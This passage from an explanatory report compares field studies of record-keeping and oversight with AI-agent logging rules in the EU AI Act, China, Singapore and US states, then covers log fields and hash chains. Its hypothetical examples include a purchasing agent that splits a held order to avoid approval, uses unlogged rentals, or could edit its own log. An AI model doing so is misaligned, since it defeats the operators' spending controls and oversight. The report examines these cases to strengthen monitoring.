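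Officers assigned cameras used them, uploading about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others. About a third of calls involved officers from both groups, so officers without cameras may have behaved as if someone were filming them. But Yokum and colleagues found no change in force or complaints in either group after the cameras arrived. To check whether bystanders' phones and security cameras had already had the same effect, they looked at incidents at night, when such cameras record less, and again found no difference.

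The trial has two limits as a comparison with other records. Officers reported their own use of force, so cameras could have hidden a real decline by prompting them to report incidents they would once have left out, though Yokum and colleagues consider a large hidden effect implausible. The trial also varied who wore a camera, not how often anyone watched the footage. At just over 11 minutes a video, 1,189 officers would produce about 145,000 hours a year, which would take more than seventy people working full-time to watch. Officers may reasonably have expected that nobody would watch most of it unless someone complained.

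### Nurses whose supervisors excused them

In rural Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan, India, a survey in 2002–2003 found small public health centres closed 56% of the time, usually because the nurse hadn't come to work. A local charity, Seva Mandir, agreed with the government to monitor nurses' attendance. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) evaluated the scheme as a randomised experiment in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*.

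The nurse at each of 33 randomly chosen single-nurse centres had to stamp a register three times each Monday with a machine that printed the date and time. Another 39 centres served as a comparison. A nurse who missed more than half of her monitored days in a month was to lose pay for each absence, and the government was to suspend her if she did so again in a second month. Seva Mandir recorded the absences, but the local health administration decided which ones to excuse and made any deductions.

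Banerjee and colleagues measured attendance separately, through unannounced visits with dated photographs. From May to October 2006, visitors found the monitored nurses present 59% of the time on Mondays, compared with 30% in the other centres. From November 2006 to June 2007, the figure was 43% in both groups. The size of the early effect is uncertain, because visits to the comparison centres began only in September and the estimated difference has a standard error of almost 15 percentage points. But the fall in the monitored nurses' attendance also appears in the official registers.

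The registers also show how the nurses avoided punishment. As attendance fell, nurses reported more "exempt days", on which they were supposedly doing official work elsewhere, while recorded absences did not rise. The increase was in activities that are hard to verify, such as surveys and immunisation work; the number of official meetings had not increased. Supervisors either granted these excuses or failed to challenge them, even though Seva Mandir sent the district's chief health officer graphs of the increase.

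Some nurses also disabled the machines that recorded their attendance. Several machines had clearly been broken on purpose, and some looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine didn't have to stamp until she had a replacement, which she could get only by meeting a monitor at the centre. In September 2007 Seva Mandir changed the rule so that a nurse had to bring in the broken machine and collect a replacement within three days.

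Banerjee and colleagues think that health officials could not easily refuse a scheme that the head of the district wanted, but faced pressure from the nurses to relax it. Excusing absences let them follow the rules on paper. Patients didn't object, perhaps because most had already given up on the public centres. *Deal with the Devil* (2014), a presentation on a scheme that recorded the attendance of Indian health workers, found a similar lack of interest among local health officers, who expected doctors to be present only half the time and did not consider attendance when they ranked staff.

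A scheme for schoolteachers worked much better. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) reports that daily monitoring with cameras, combined with attendance-based pay, cut teachers' absence by 21 percentage points. Seva Mandir both collected the records and ran the schools, so it wanted the teachers there and could apply the consequences itself. In the health centres, it could only pass the records on.

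### Audits and village meetings

The theory of oversight leaves open whether patrols or alarms work better in practice. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested both in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. The team in charge of each road already had to explain its spending to an open village meeting. The money came in three instalments, and the meeting had to approve the team's account before each of the last two. Only 30 to 50 of a village's roughly 2,500 adults came, mostly members of the local elite.

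To measure corruption, Olken sent engineers to dig holes in the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors checked local prices and wages. He also built short test roads to find out how much material is normally lost without theft. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. In villages without the extra audits, about 28% of the reported spending on roads was missing, so the duty to present accounts had left considerable room for theft.

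Olken told randomly selected villages in advance that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project. Elsewhere the chance of an audit was about 4%. In the audited villages, 19% of spending was missing, about 8 percentage points less than elsewhere. The estimate is moderately robust, falling to 4.8 points in one calculation for the roads alone but staying at about 9 when he includes connected works such as culverts. The reductions were similar in villages audited during construction and in those audited only after the engineers had finished measuring. Officials therefore seem to have responded to the prospect of an audit rather than to corrections by the auditors.

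Almost a fifth of the money went missing even when villages were certain to be audited. The deterrence condition helps explain why, since a report that is certain to be read deters less if the reader can't prove a violation or the sanction is small. Auditors found some fault in 90% of villages, but most of the faults were procedural, such as incomplete receipts, and would not have supported a prosecution. However, the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, which could embarrass officials and cost them votes. Olken estimated that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages where the village head faced re-election within two years.

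The audits may also have diverted some of the corruption into hiring, since auditors did not check who had worked on the road. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became about 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely, compared with an average of 30% for all households. Officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but Olken found some evidence of favouritism, such as relatives being more likely to hold the better-paid jobs.

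To test community oversight, Olken had helpers distribute 300 or 500 invitations before each accountability meeting in some villages. In others, they attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations. Invitations alone raised attendance by about 40%, and in villages that received the forms, people returned about 140 completed ones per meeting. Missing spending fell by at most about 3 percentage points, which Olken could not distinguish from zero.

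The average effect was small because invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, which made up much more of the cost. Workers could demand their own pay at a meeting, but no individual villager lost much when a load of gravel disappeared. This matches the objection that fire alarms miss harms spread thinly over many people. The comment forms did reduce missing spending where schools distributed them, an arrangement that kept village officials from giving them mainly to their supporters.

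A later reanalysis by Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), *Monitoring Corruption*, found that the invitations and forms had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. They argue that villagers leave monitoring to the auditors when they expect an audit. If so, Olken's average underestimates how much complaints can achieve where there is no audit, and a principal can't simply add the effects of audits and complaints.

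### Comparing the six records

| Record | Reason required | Reader | Consequences | Shift to what is not recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York police stops | Yes, for every stop | Supervisors, after each shift | Officers feared discipline | None detected | Fewer fruitless stops |
| Pointing a gun | A report each time | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Fewer gun deaths, but cause uncertain |
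| Truck drivers' hours | No | Inspectors | Strict enforcement after three months | Speeding and other unsafe driving | Fewer hours violations, no clear fall in crashes |
| Police body cameras | No | Unclear | Discipline possible | None detected | No detectable change |
| Nurses' attendance | Only for absences | Charity and health officials | Pay cuts at first, few later | Excuses and broken machines | Early improvement, then none |
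| Village road spending | Accounts and receipts | Auditors, where assigned | Public exposure, rarely prosecution | Jobs for relatives | About 8 points less missing money |

The settings differ in too many ways to attribute the differences between rows to any one feature. The better evidence comes from cases where one feature changed while the record stayed much the same. In New York, conduct improved when supervisors began to receive the reasons that officers already had to write. In Indonesia, every village kept accounts, but conduct improved in those that expected an auditor. In Udaipur, the stamping continued after officials stopped imposing the consequences, but the benefit disappeared. These cases are fairly strong evidence that a record's effect on people depends on whether someone reads it and whether consequences follow. The body-camera trial is consistent with this, though it doesn't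 test it.

None of the studies isolates the effect of having to give a reason. In New York, an officer with only a hunch may have found it hard to write a convincing account and decided not to make the stop. But in Udaipur, allowing reasons weakened the system, because a nurse could claim to be doing a survey and nobody checked. Requiring a reason probably restrains people only when whoever reads it can check it and is willing to reject it.

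Displacement seems most likely when people still want the same result and have another way to get it. Truck drivers still wanted to cover the miles, and could do so by speeding. New York officers could avoid making a doubtful stop, which was easier than hiding one. Monitoring doesn't always push bad conduct into unmonitored hours. In the first months in Udaipur, nurses in the monitored single-nurse centres were also present more often on the days when they didn't have to stamp.

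### Applying the results to AI agents

The failure in Udaipur could easily recur with AI agents, because the overseers were the ones who failed. Suppose an AI purchasing agent's log flags every order above the spending limit, and the office manager is judged on whether the stockroom is full. He may start marking each flagged order as urgent. The log would still be accurate and the limit would still be in the agent's instructions, but neither would restrict what the agent bought.

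Displacement doesn't depend on fear either. If the firm caps and logs the cost of orders but still tells the agent to keep every printer running, the agent might rent a printer under a contract that the spending log doesn't count. Like the truck driver, it would pursue the same goal by a means still available. The firm therefore needs to monitor the outcomes it cares about, such as total cost, as well as the logged orders.

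If an agent can keep buying while its logging software is down, the outage suspends oversight, just as the broken stamp machines did. A payment program that rejects unlogged orders would close this gap.

The New York and Indonesian results apply less well to AI agents. Officers dropped doubtful stops as soon as they thought supervisors were looking, and village officials stole less even before the auditors came. Both groups feared blame, but an operator can't count on an AI agent to do so. Experiments on AI models themselves are needed to find out whether they behave differently when they appear to be observed.

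An AI agent can write a reason so easily that requiring one is useful mainly for the facts it gives a reviewer to check. If the agent writes that the approved supplier had no paper in stock, software can compare that with the supplier's catalogue. But if it writes only that the need was urgent, the reviewer knows little more than the health officials did when a nurse reported that she had been out doing a survey.

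## Logging and reporting duties in current AI rules

The field studies suggest that a record changes conduct when somebody reads it and consequences follow. A legislature that wants logs from AI systems therefore has to decide what the logs contain, choose who reads them, and give that reader some power. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, has the most detailed rules on these matters. China and Singapore have published guidance on AI agents, and three American states regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models.

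*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended EU AI Act. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it for work. If a firm licenses a purchasing agent from a software company, the software company is the provider and the firm is the deployer. The deployer is usually the agent's operator.

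### Which agents the European duties cover

The AI Act's duties on logging and human oversight apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, and so do most of its rules on reporting incidents. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts or machinery, that need a third-party safety assessment. Others are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their intended use, such as sorting job applications, allocating work according to employees' behaviour, scoring people's creditworthiness or deciding who receives public benefits.

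The list does not include buying office supplies, writing software or answering email. An agent that does these tasks may spend a firm's money or delete its files, but the Act's logging articles don't require anyone to keep a record of those actions.

A system's intended purpose plays an important role in its classification, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The Act defines this purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Two agents with the same access to a firm's email can therefore fall into different classes if one provider offers its agent for screening job candidates and the other for arranging meetings.

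Under the draft guidelines, providers of general-purpose agents can't avoid the high-risk class by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms of service if the product's marketing and examples promote those uses, according to William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that putting a person in charge of the final decision doesn't help either, because human involvement can't change a system's intended purpose. On the reading in Enzai's *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification*, a company's commentary, providers also can't avoid the class by dividing the work among several agents, because an agent that directs others towards a high-risk decision counts as one system together with the agents it directs.

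The European Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems are not binding, though national authorities are expected to follow them, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* points out. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026).

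A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk and does only a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for an assessment by someone else. An agent that converts applicants' CVs to a standard format might qualify, but one that profiles the applicants cannot. The provider makes this judgement itself, and must document it before selling the system and register the system in a public database.

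An operator can also bring an agent into the high-risk class. If the office manager asks the purchasing agent to rank job applicants as well, the firm has changed the agent's intended purpose and, under Article 25, takes on a provider's duties in addition to a deployer's. The manager may not realise that one new instruction has this effect.

The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrowed the route through regulated products by excluding systems that serve only purposes such as convenience, automation or efficiency. But a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that controls a lift's brakes would count, but one that schedules the lift's cleaning probably would not.

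### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, days before that deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council explain that technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

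The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring after sale and incident reporting. But these articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet, so providers are unlikely to have to file incident reports under Article 73 before December 2027. A separate duty already applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful models. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required these companies to track serious incidents involving their models and report them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

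Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, although companies update agents so often that few may remain exempt that long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### What the logs must contain and who keeps them

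Suppose the firm buys a separate agent to screen job applications, which is a high-risk use. Under Article 12, the provider must build the agent so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the product after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

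The article doesn't list those events for most systems. It doesn't mention which tools an agent used, which instruction it followed or who authorised the action. A provider might decide that it is enough to log the time, the application number and the resulting score. That would be a basic action log, but an outsider couldn't use it to work out on whose authority the agent rejected an applicant.

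Article 12 sets more specific logging requirements for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. The logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and which people verified the result. The last item makes a named person answerable for the check, which Article 12 does not require for a hiring agent.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy the article when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures in such work come from confusion about who was responsible for what, or from a failure to exercise oversight, and an ordinary system log doesn't show either. The argument fits the article's stated purposes well, but the article's wording could allow a less detailed log. Compliance with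 the article also doesn't settle whether a log could support a legal finding.

Article 12 is also a design rule, requiring that a system be *able* to record. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs it generates. None of these articles expressly requires a deployer to leave recording on. A deployer that turned it off would probably breach its duties to monitor the system and follow the provider's instructions, but an explicit rule would be safer.

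Both parties must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The provider must keep its technical documentation available for ten years. Six months is short when the person harmed by a decision may be slow to find out. An applicant rejected in January who first suspects discrimination in September could find that the firm has already deleted the log entry. Congress discovered unreported international agreements years later because the texts still existed.

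Each party has to keep only the logs under its control. If the hiring agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider probably holds most of them. If the agent sends part of the work to another company's tool, both parties may lack that company's logs. The Act requires the provider and such suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and the provider could use that agreement to obtain the missing logs.

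An authority can obtain a provider's logs through a reasoned request under Article 21, and must keep them confidential. The article gives journalists and advocacy groups no right to read the logs, which in this respect resemble the State Department's unpublished cover memos.

A provider or deployer that neglects its logging duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a company with a turnover of €4 million can be fined at most €120,000.

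### Who must watch, and what they can do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system with a button or something similar. The article also addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

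This meets several of the conditions under which a log can constrain an agent, including a reviewer who has the power to act. But the Act doesn't set a minimum for how much the reviewer must look at. Article 26(5) requires a deployer to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the duty depends heavily on what the provider wrote in them. Suppose the hiring agent screens 2,000 applications a week. Unless the instructions set a review rate, a firm can check 20 of them or all 2,000 and in either case claim to be monitoring the agent.

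A deployer that has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. This is probably the closest the Act comes to requiring deployers to stop using an ordinary high-risk system because of a bad log entry, but it depends on somebody reading the entry and recognising the risk.

Article 72 requires the provider itself to collect and analyse data on how its systems perform throughout their lifetime, including how they interact with other AI systems where relevant. The provider must write a plan for this. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin, to publish guidance with a template. The data duty excludes sensitive operational data from police forces, so providers will know less about how their systems perform in police use.

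In both cases the reader has an interest in finding little wrong, because the deployer bought the system to save time and the provider wants to keep selling it. The health officials in Udaipur had a similar conflict of interest when they excused nurses' absences. If authorities check, the threat of a fine gives companies a reason to take monitoring more seriously than those officials did.

### Reports of serious incidents

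Article 73 is the Act's nearest equivalent to a statutory reporting requirement. Once a provider has established a likely link between its system and a serious incident, it must report the incident to the national authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the hiring agent rejected every applicant over fifty, that would probably count as a serious incident.

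The general deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The deadline is shorter for some incidents: 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report by the deadline and finish it later.

After reporting, the provider must investigate and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule protects evidence but doesn't extend the six-month period for keeping logs. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Congressional committees have no comparable deadline for the reports they receive.

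The amendment changed who receives some of these reports. When one company has developed both an AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on, the AI Office now generally supervises that system, with exceptions for financial institutions and border authorities, among others. Many leading agents come from companies that train their own models, so the AI Office would supervise those agents if they were high-risk. The office can inspect premises, demand explanations and order a company to retain data, which would stop the company from deleting logs after six months. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

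The penalties for failing to report an incident are uneven. Article 99 lists the provisions whose breach can lead to the 3% fine. The list includes the deployer's duty to inform others of an incident but not the provider's duty to report one, so for most providers the penalty seems to depend on national law. The AI Office, however, may impose the 3% fine for breaches of provisions not on the list, so two providers that conceal similar incidents could face quite different fines if only one of them built its own model.

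### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a hiring decision contains a lot of personal information, which may include the applicant's CV, the agent's assessment and messages from the manager who gave the instructions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. An applicant may reasonably want the firm to delete a log that a reviewer would like to have in full.

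The AI Act partly resolves this conflict by letting data-protection law override its six-month minimum, but a firm must still work out how long it can justify keeping each kind of entry. The GDPR permits processing that a legal duty requires, which gives the hiring agent's operator a solid basis for the logs it must keep. The purchasing agent's operator has no logging duty under the Act, so it needs another justification, such as a legitimate interest in preventing fraud. A detailed log may therefore be harder to defend for the purchasing agent, even though the law considers it less dangerous.

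Another answer is to separate the record of an action from the personal data involved, as the Act does for police searches of recorded footage. Police who use high-risk biometric software to look for a suspect generally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority. If authorisation is refused, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. But they must still document each use in the police file, so a supervisor can later see that an unauthorised search took place.

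The firm could similarly keep an entry showing that the agent rejected application 4417 at 10:02 under a particular instruction, and store the CV separately with an earlier deletion date. A reviewer who opens the log after the CV is deleted can confirm the rejection but may not be able to judge whether it was fair.

Protecting logs against tampering can also conflict with laws that require deletion. Engineers can link each log entry to the previous one with a digital fingerprint, so that altering or removing an entry breaks the chain, even if the law requires the deletion. If the chain contains only a fingerprint of the personal text, the firm can delete the text and leave the chain intact. This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because even a fingerprint can count as personal data if somebody could use it to identify a person.

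### Guidance in China and Singapore

Under China's *AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0*, published by a national standards committee, operators of large-model services should keep logs of system and user activity. Unlike Article 12, the framework doesn't limit logging to a list of high-risk uses. The national computer emergency response centre also recommends a complete mechanism for logging and auditing the operations of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers.

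These documents are guidance and set no penalties of their own. China's Cybersecurity Law, which is binding, requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. But a network log may show only that a computer contacted a supplier's website at 9:17, not what the agent ordered or why.

The Cyberspace Administration of China also issued a guide to AI agents in 2026. It calls for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and certification. Such a platform would help with fire-alarm oversight, because a company harmed by somebody else's agent can't easily complain if it doesn't know whose agent it was.

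Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that an organisation can track what the agent did and establish who is accountable for it. It also recommends checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, particularly one that is high-stakes or hard to reverse. A sensible checkpoint for the purchasing agent would be before it places a large order that the supplier won't take back.

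Unlike the AI Act, a separate framework from Singapore's Government Technology Agency sorts agents by what they can do. An agent that can make payments and browse the web would need controls on those abilities, whether it buys toner or screens applicants. This seems the better approach for agents with many uses, because the same tools can do damage whatever their stated purpose. The framework's disadvantage is that it is voluntary.

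### American state laws on developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover how developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models, manage severe risks and what they report when something goes wrong. None of them requires a log of each action an agent takes.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

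The definition of an incident is narrow and would not normally cover a purchasing agent wiping a supplier's database. However, a developer must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer could hardly discover such deception without recording what its models do and reading the records, but the law doesn't require it to keep these logs.

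California also lets members of the public report incidents. But the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders will have to rely on anonymised yearly summaries.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual outside audits from 2028. This requirement comes closest to the announced audits of village roads in Indonesia. However, the auditors will examine developers, so an operator whose agent misbehaves has no particular reason to expect an audit.

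### The duties compared

| Rule | Who owes it | What, and when | Who reads it | What prompts a review | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU logs (Articles 12, 19, 26(6)) | Provider builds in logging; provider and deployer keep the logs they control | Events relevant to risk and monitoring, kept for at least six months | Deployer, provider, or an authority on request | Routine monitoring or a reasoned request | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
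| EU human oversight (Articles 14, 26) | Provider designs for it; deployer assigns staff | Oversight during use, with no separate record | Assigned staff | Anomalies or signs of risk | Same as for logs |
| EU monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Provider | Performance data throughout the system's lifetime | Provider | The provider's own plan | National penalties, or AI Office fines |
| EU incident reports (Article 73) | Provider | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office | A serious incident | National penalties, or AI Office fines |
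| EU biometric identification (Articles 5, 14, 26) | Police and other deployers | Authorisation or a check by two people, usually before acting | Court or independent authority; two trained staff | Each use or match, with exceptions | Possible fines; use stops if authorisation is refused |
| Chinese framework and security advice | Operators | System and user activity, during operation | Operator | Left largely to the operator | No penalty in the guidance itself |
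| Singapore's agentic framework | Organisations that use agents | Each agent's identity and conduct; approval at checkpoints | Staff | High-stakes or irreversible actions | None, as it is voluntary |
| California, New York and Illinois | Frontier developers | Incident reports within 15 days or 72 hours; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | State offices; outside auditors in Illinois | An incident, or the yearly audit | Penalties of up to $1 million in California and $3 million in New York |

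Most of the logs in the table are kept in case someone asks for them later, so they mainly support fire-alarm oversight. The AI Act makes it easier to complain in some respects. Deployers must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, and employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. A rejected applicant therefore at least knows that an AI system was involved, and can complain to an authority that can request the logs. This doesn't help people who never learn that the system treated them worse than others.

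The Act's monitoring duties and the Illinois audits require someone to look for problems without waiting for a complaint, as a police patrol does. Companies monitor themselves frequently under the European rules, while the Illinois audits are independent but happen once a year. Incident reports are closer to an alarm, but the developer or provider has to report itself, which it has some reason to avoid. The value of these reports depends on the chance that an authority would find out anyway, from a victim, an employee or the logs.

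Biometric identification is the only use of AI for which binding rules require a record or check before an individual action can go ahead. Two trained people must each confirm a match from a remote identification system before a deployer acts on it, although national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Before police use live facial recognition in a public place, a court or independent authority must approve a reasoned request. In urgent cases, they may start the search first and request approval within 24 hours. Similar emergency exceptions also weaken the US requirement to report arms sales to Congress and wait before completing them.

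Other preconditions apply to a whole system rather than to each action. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that the Act requires to be registered in the EU database if it is missing from there. Once the hiring agent has passed these checks, it can screen its 2,000 applications a week without anyone having to approve a record before it acts.

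In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's authority should be checked each time it tries to use a tool. They want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated and open to challenge afterwards, but find that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three. The AI Act provides some traceability for high-risk systems and some opportunity for challenge. For an ordinary purchasing agent, none of the rules in the table requires a check before each order, so the firm has to decide for itself whether its payment program should refuse an order.

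## What an agent's log records and whether a reviewer can use it

The AI Act does not require logs from an agent that only buys office supplies, and where it does require logs, it leaves most of their contents open. The firm or the agent's vendor therefore chooses what each entry contains, and that choice largely determines which questions a reviewer can answer later.

### One entry, field by field

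Suppose the purchasing agent's 9:17 order produces the following entry.

| Field | Entry | What it helps a reviewer check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 March, 9:17:04 a.m. | Whether the agent's authority was in force |
| Agent | Purchasing agent, version 2.4 | Which agent acted, and in which version |
| Acting for | The office manager | Whose instruction it followed |
| Tool | Place order | What kind of action it took |
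| Parameters | 30 boxes of paper, $180, supplier 12, main office | Whether the order was within the limits |
| Approval | Permission 5531, granted by the manager on 2 March | Who authorised the order, and on what terms |
| Outcome | Accepted, confirmation 88213 | Whether the order went through, and which invoice matches it |

Designers can easily leave out an action's parameters, the details that determine its effect. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The draft's seven minimum fields include the action the agent requested but not its parameters, such as who receives an email. A purchasing log that met only this minimum could show that the agent placed an order at 9:17 but not whether it was for thirty boxes or three thousand.

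In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether an action appears in the log and whether the log has enough detail to reconstruct it. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule. For example, a log without suppliers' names can't show that the agent used only approved suppliers, however many entries it has.

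The approval field needs particular care. Zhao distinguishes a confirmation in the agent's own chat window from a permission that a separate server issues for specified details, such as a recipient and a file. The confirmation shows only that someone using the manager's account clicked a button, whereas the permission shows what that person approved, but not whether they understood it.

A log of completed actions can also leave out how the agent arrived at them. Suppose the payment program holds every order above $200 for the manager's approval. The agent tries to order $360 worth of toner. The program holds the order, so the agent cancels it and places two orders for $180 each. If the log omits the cancelled attempt, a reviewer sees two ordinary purchases. Nian and colleagues find that existing tools rarely record retries, approvals and hand-offs as identifiable steps.

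*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises compliance guidance that lists similar fields and adds what data the agent used and how sensitive it was. The guidance recommends recording each event as it happens rather than reconstructing it after the task is over. A summary the agent wrote at the end of the week would have much the same weakness as an agency's annual report.

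### Who writes the log

The agent, the software that runs it and the outside service it acts on can each keep a record of the same order.

| Writer | What it can omit | What it can misstate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Any step it leaves out of its account | Its reasons, or whether an action succeeded |
| The software that runs the agent | Actions taken by a route that bypasses it | The result, if the supplier's reply never arrives |
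| The supplier | Everything inside the firm, including the approval | Who placed the order, if a person and an agent share an account |

An agent that writes its own log is like an agency that writes its own report. A collection compiled outside the State Department revealed possible gaps in the department's reports to Congress. Similarly, a firm can look for gaps in its agent's log by comparing it with a supplier's invoices.

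The software around an agent keeps a more reliable record of whatever passes through it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe two ways to capture an agent's actions. The software can report each step to a recorder as it happens, or a relay between the agent and its tools can copy what passes through. Each method misses calls that take another route. Kainan and Hershman also want the stored log and its signing key kept out of reach of the agent's tools. An agent with permission to edit files might otherwise be able to edit its own log.

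A log that the agent has no part in writing protects the firm from its agent, but regulators and customers are still relying on the firm to report on itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when an operator keeps a log on its own systems, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

Zhao shows how to check separate records against one another, using the example of an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent in March, under a stated version of the firm's policy. The agent keeps a log, a server records permissions, and a mail gateway records deliveries. For one email, all three records show the same recipient and attachment, so the email followed the policy.

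For another email, the gateway recorded a delivery and the agent logged a click in its chat window, but the server had issued no permission. If the server's log is complete, this email alone refutes the firm's claim. The firm had lost the server's log for the hour of a third email while moving its files. Zhao does not count this email as a violation, because the server may have issued permission. The State Department's misfiled memo on Afghanistan had likewise looked like a failure to report.

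### What a chain of hashes can prove

A reviewer also needs to know whether anybody has altered the log since the events it describes. One safeguard is to link the entries with digital fingerprints, which engineers call hashes. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry has a sequence number *n* and contents *e*ₙ. Its hash *h*ₙ also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ).

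H is the rule for calculating a hash. A toy version starts from zero, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the order's price in dollars, and keeps the last three digits. With orders of $180, $40 and $95, the first hash is 180. The second is 300, the last three digits of 7 × 180 + 40 = 1,300.

| Order | Original price | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after changing order 1 to $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
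| 1 | $180 | 180 | 80 |
| 2 | $40 | 300 | 600 |
| 3 | $95 | 195 | 295 |

If someone changes the price of order 1 to $80 to hide part of the spending, a reviewer who recalculates the chain gets 80 where the log has 180. If the person corrects that fingerprint too, the mismatch moves to order 2. They have to recalculate every later fingerprint, and the chain then ends in 295 instead of 195. An accountant who had written down 195 the night before would notice. With the toy rule, the person could avoid detection by choosing prices that give the same three digits, but a real hash function such as SHA-256 makes it impractical to find altered entries that give the same fingerprint.

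The accountant's copy of the latest hash is essential. *AuditWeave* (2026) acknowledges that a chain alone does not protect against someone who controls the stored log and recalculates every hash. Deleting the last few entries also leaves a shorter chain that is still consistent. The copy exposes both kinds of tampering, but only for entries made before the accountant took it.

None of this shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the software had recorded the first order as $18 from the start, the chain would preserve the wrong price. *AuditWeave* assumes that the recorder captures events accurately.

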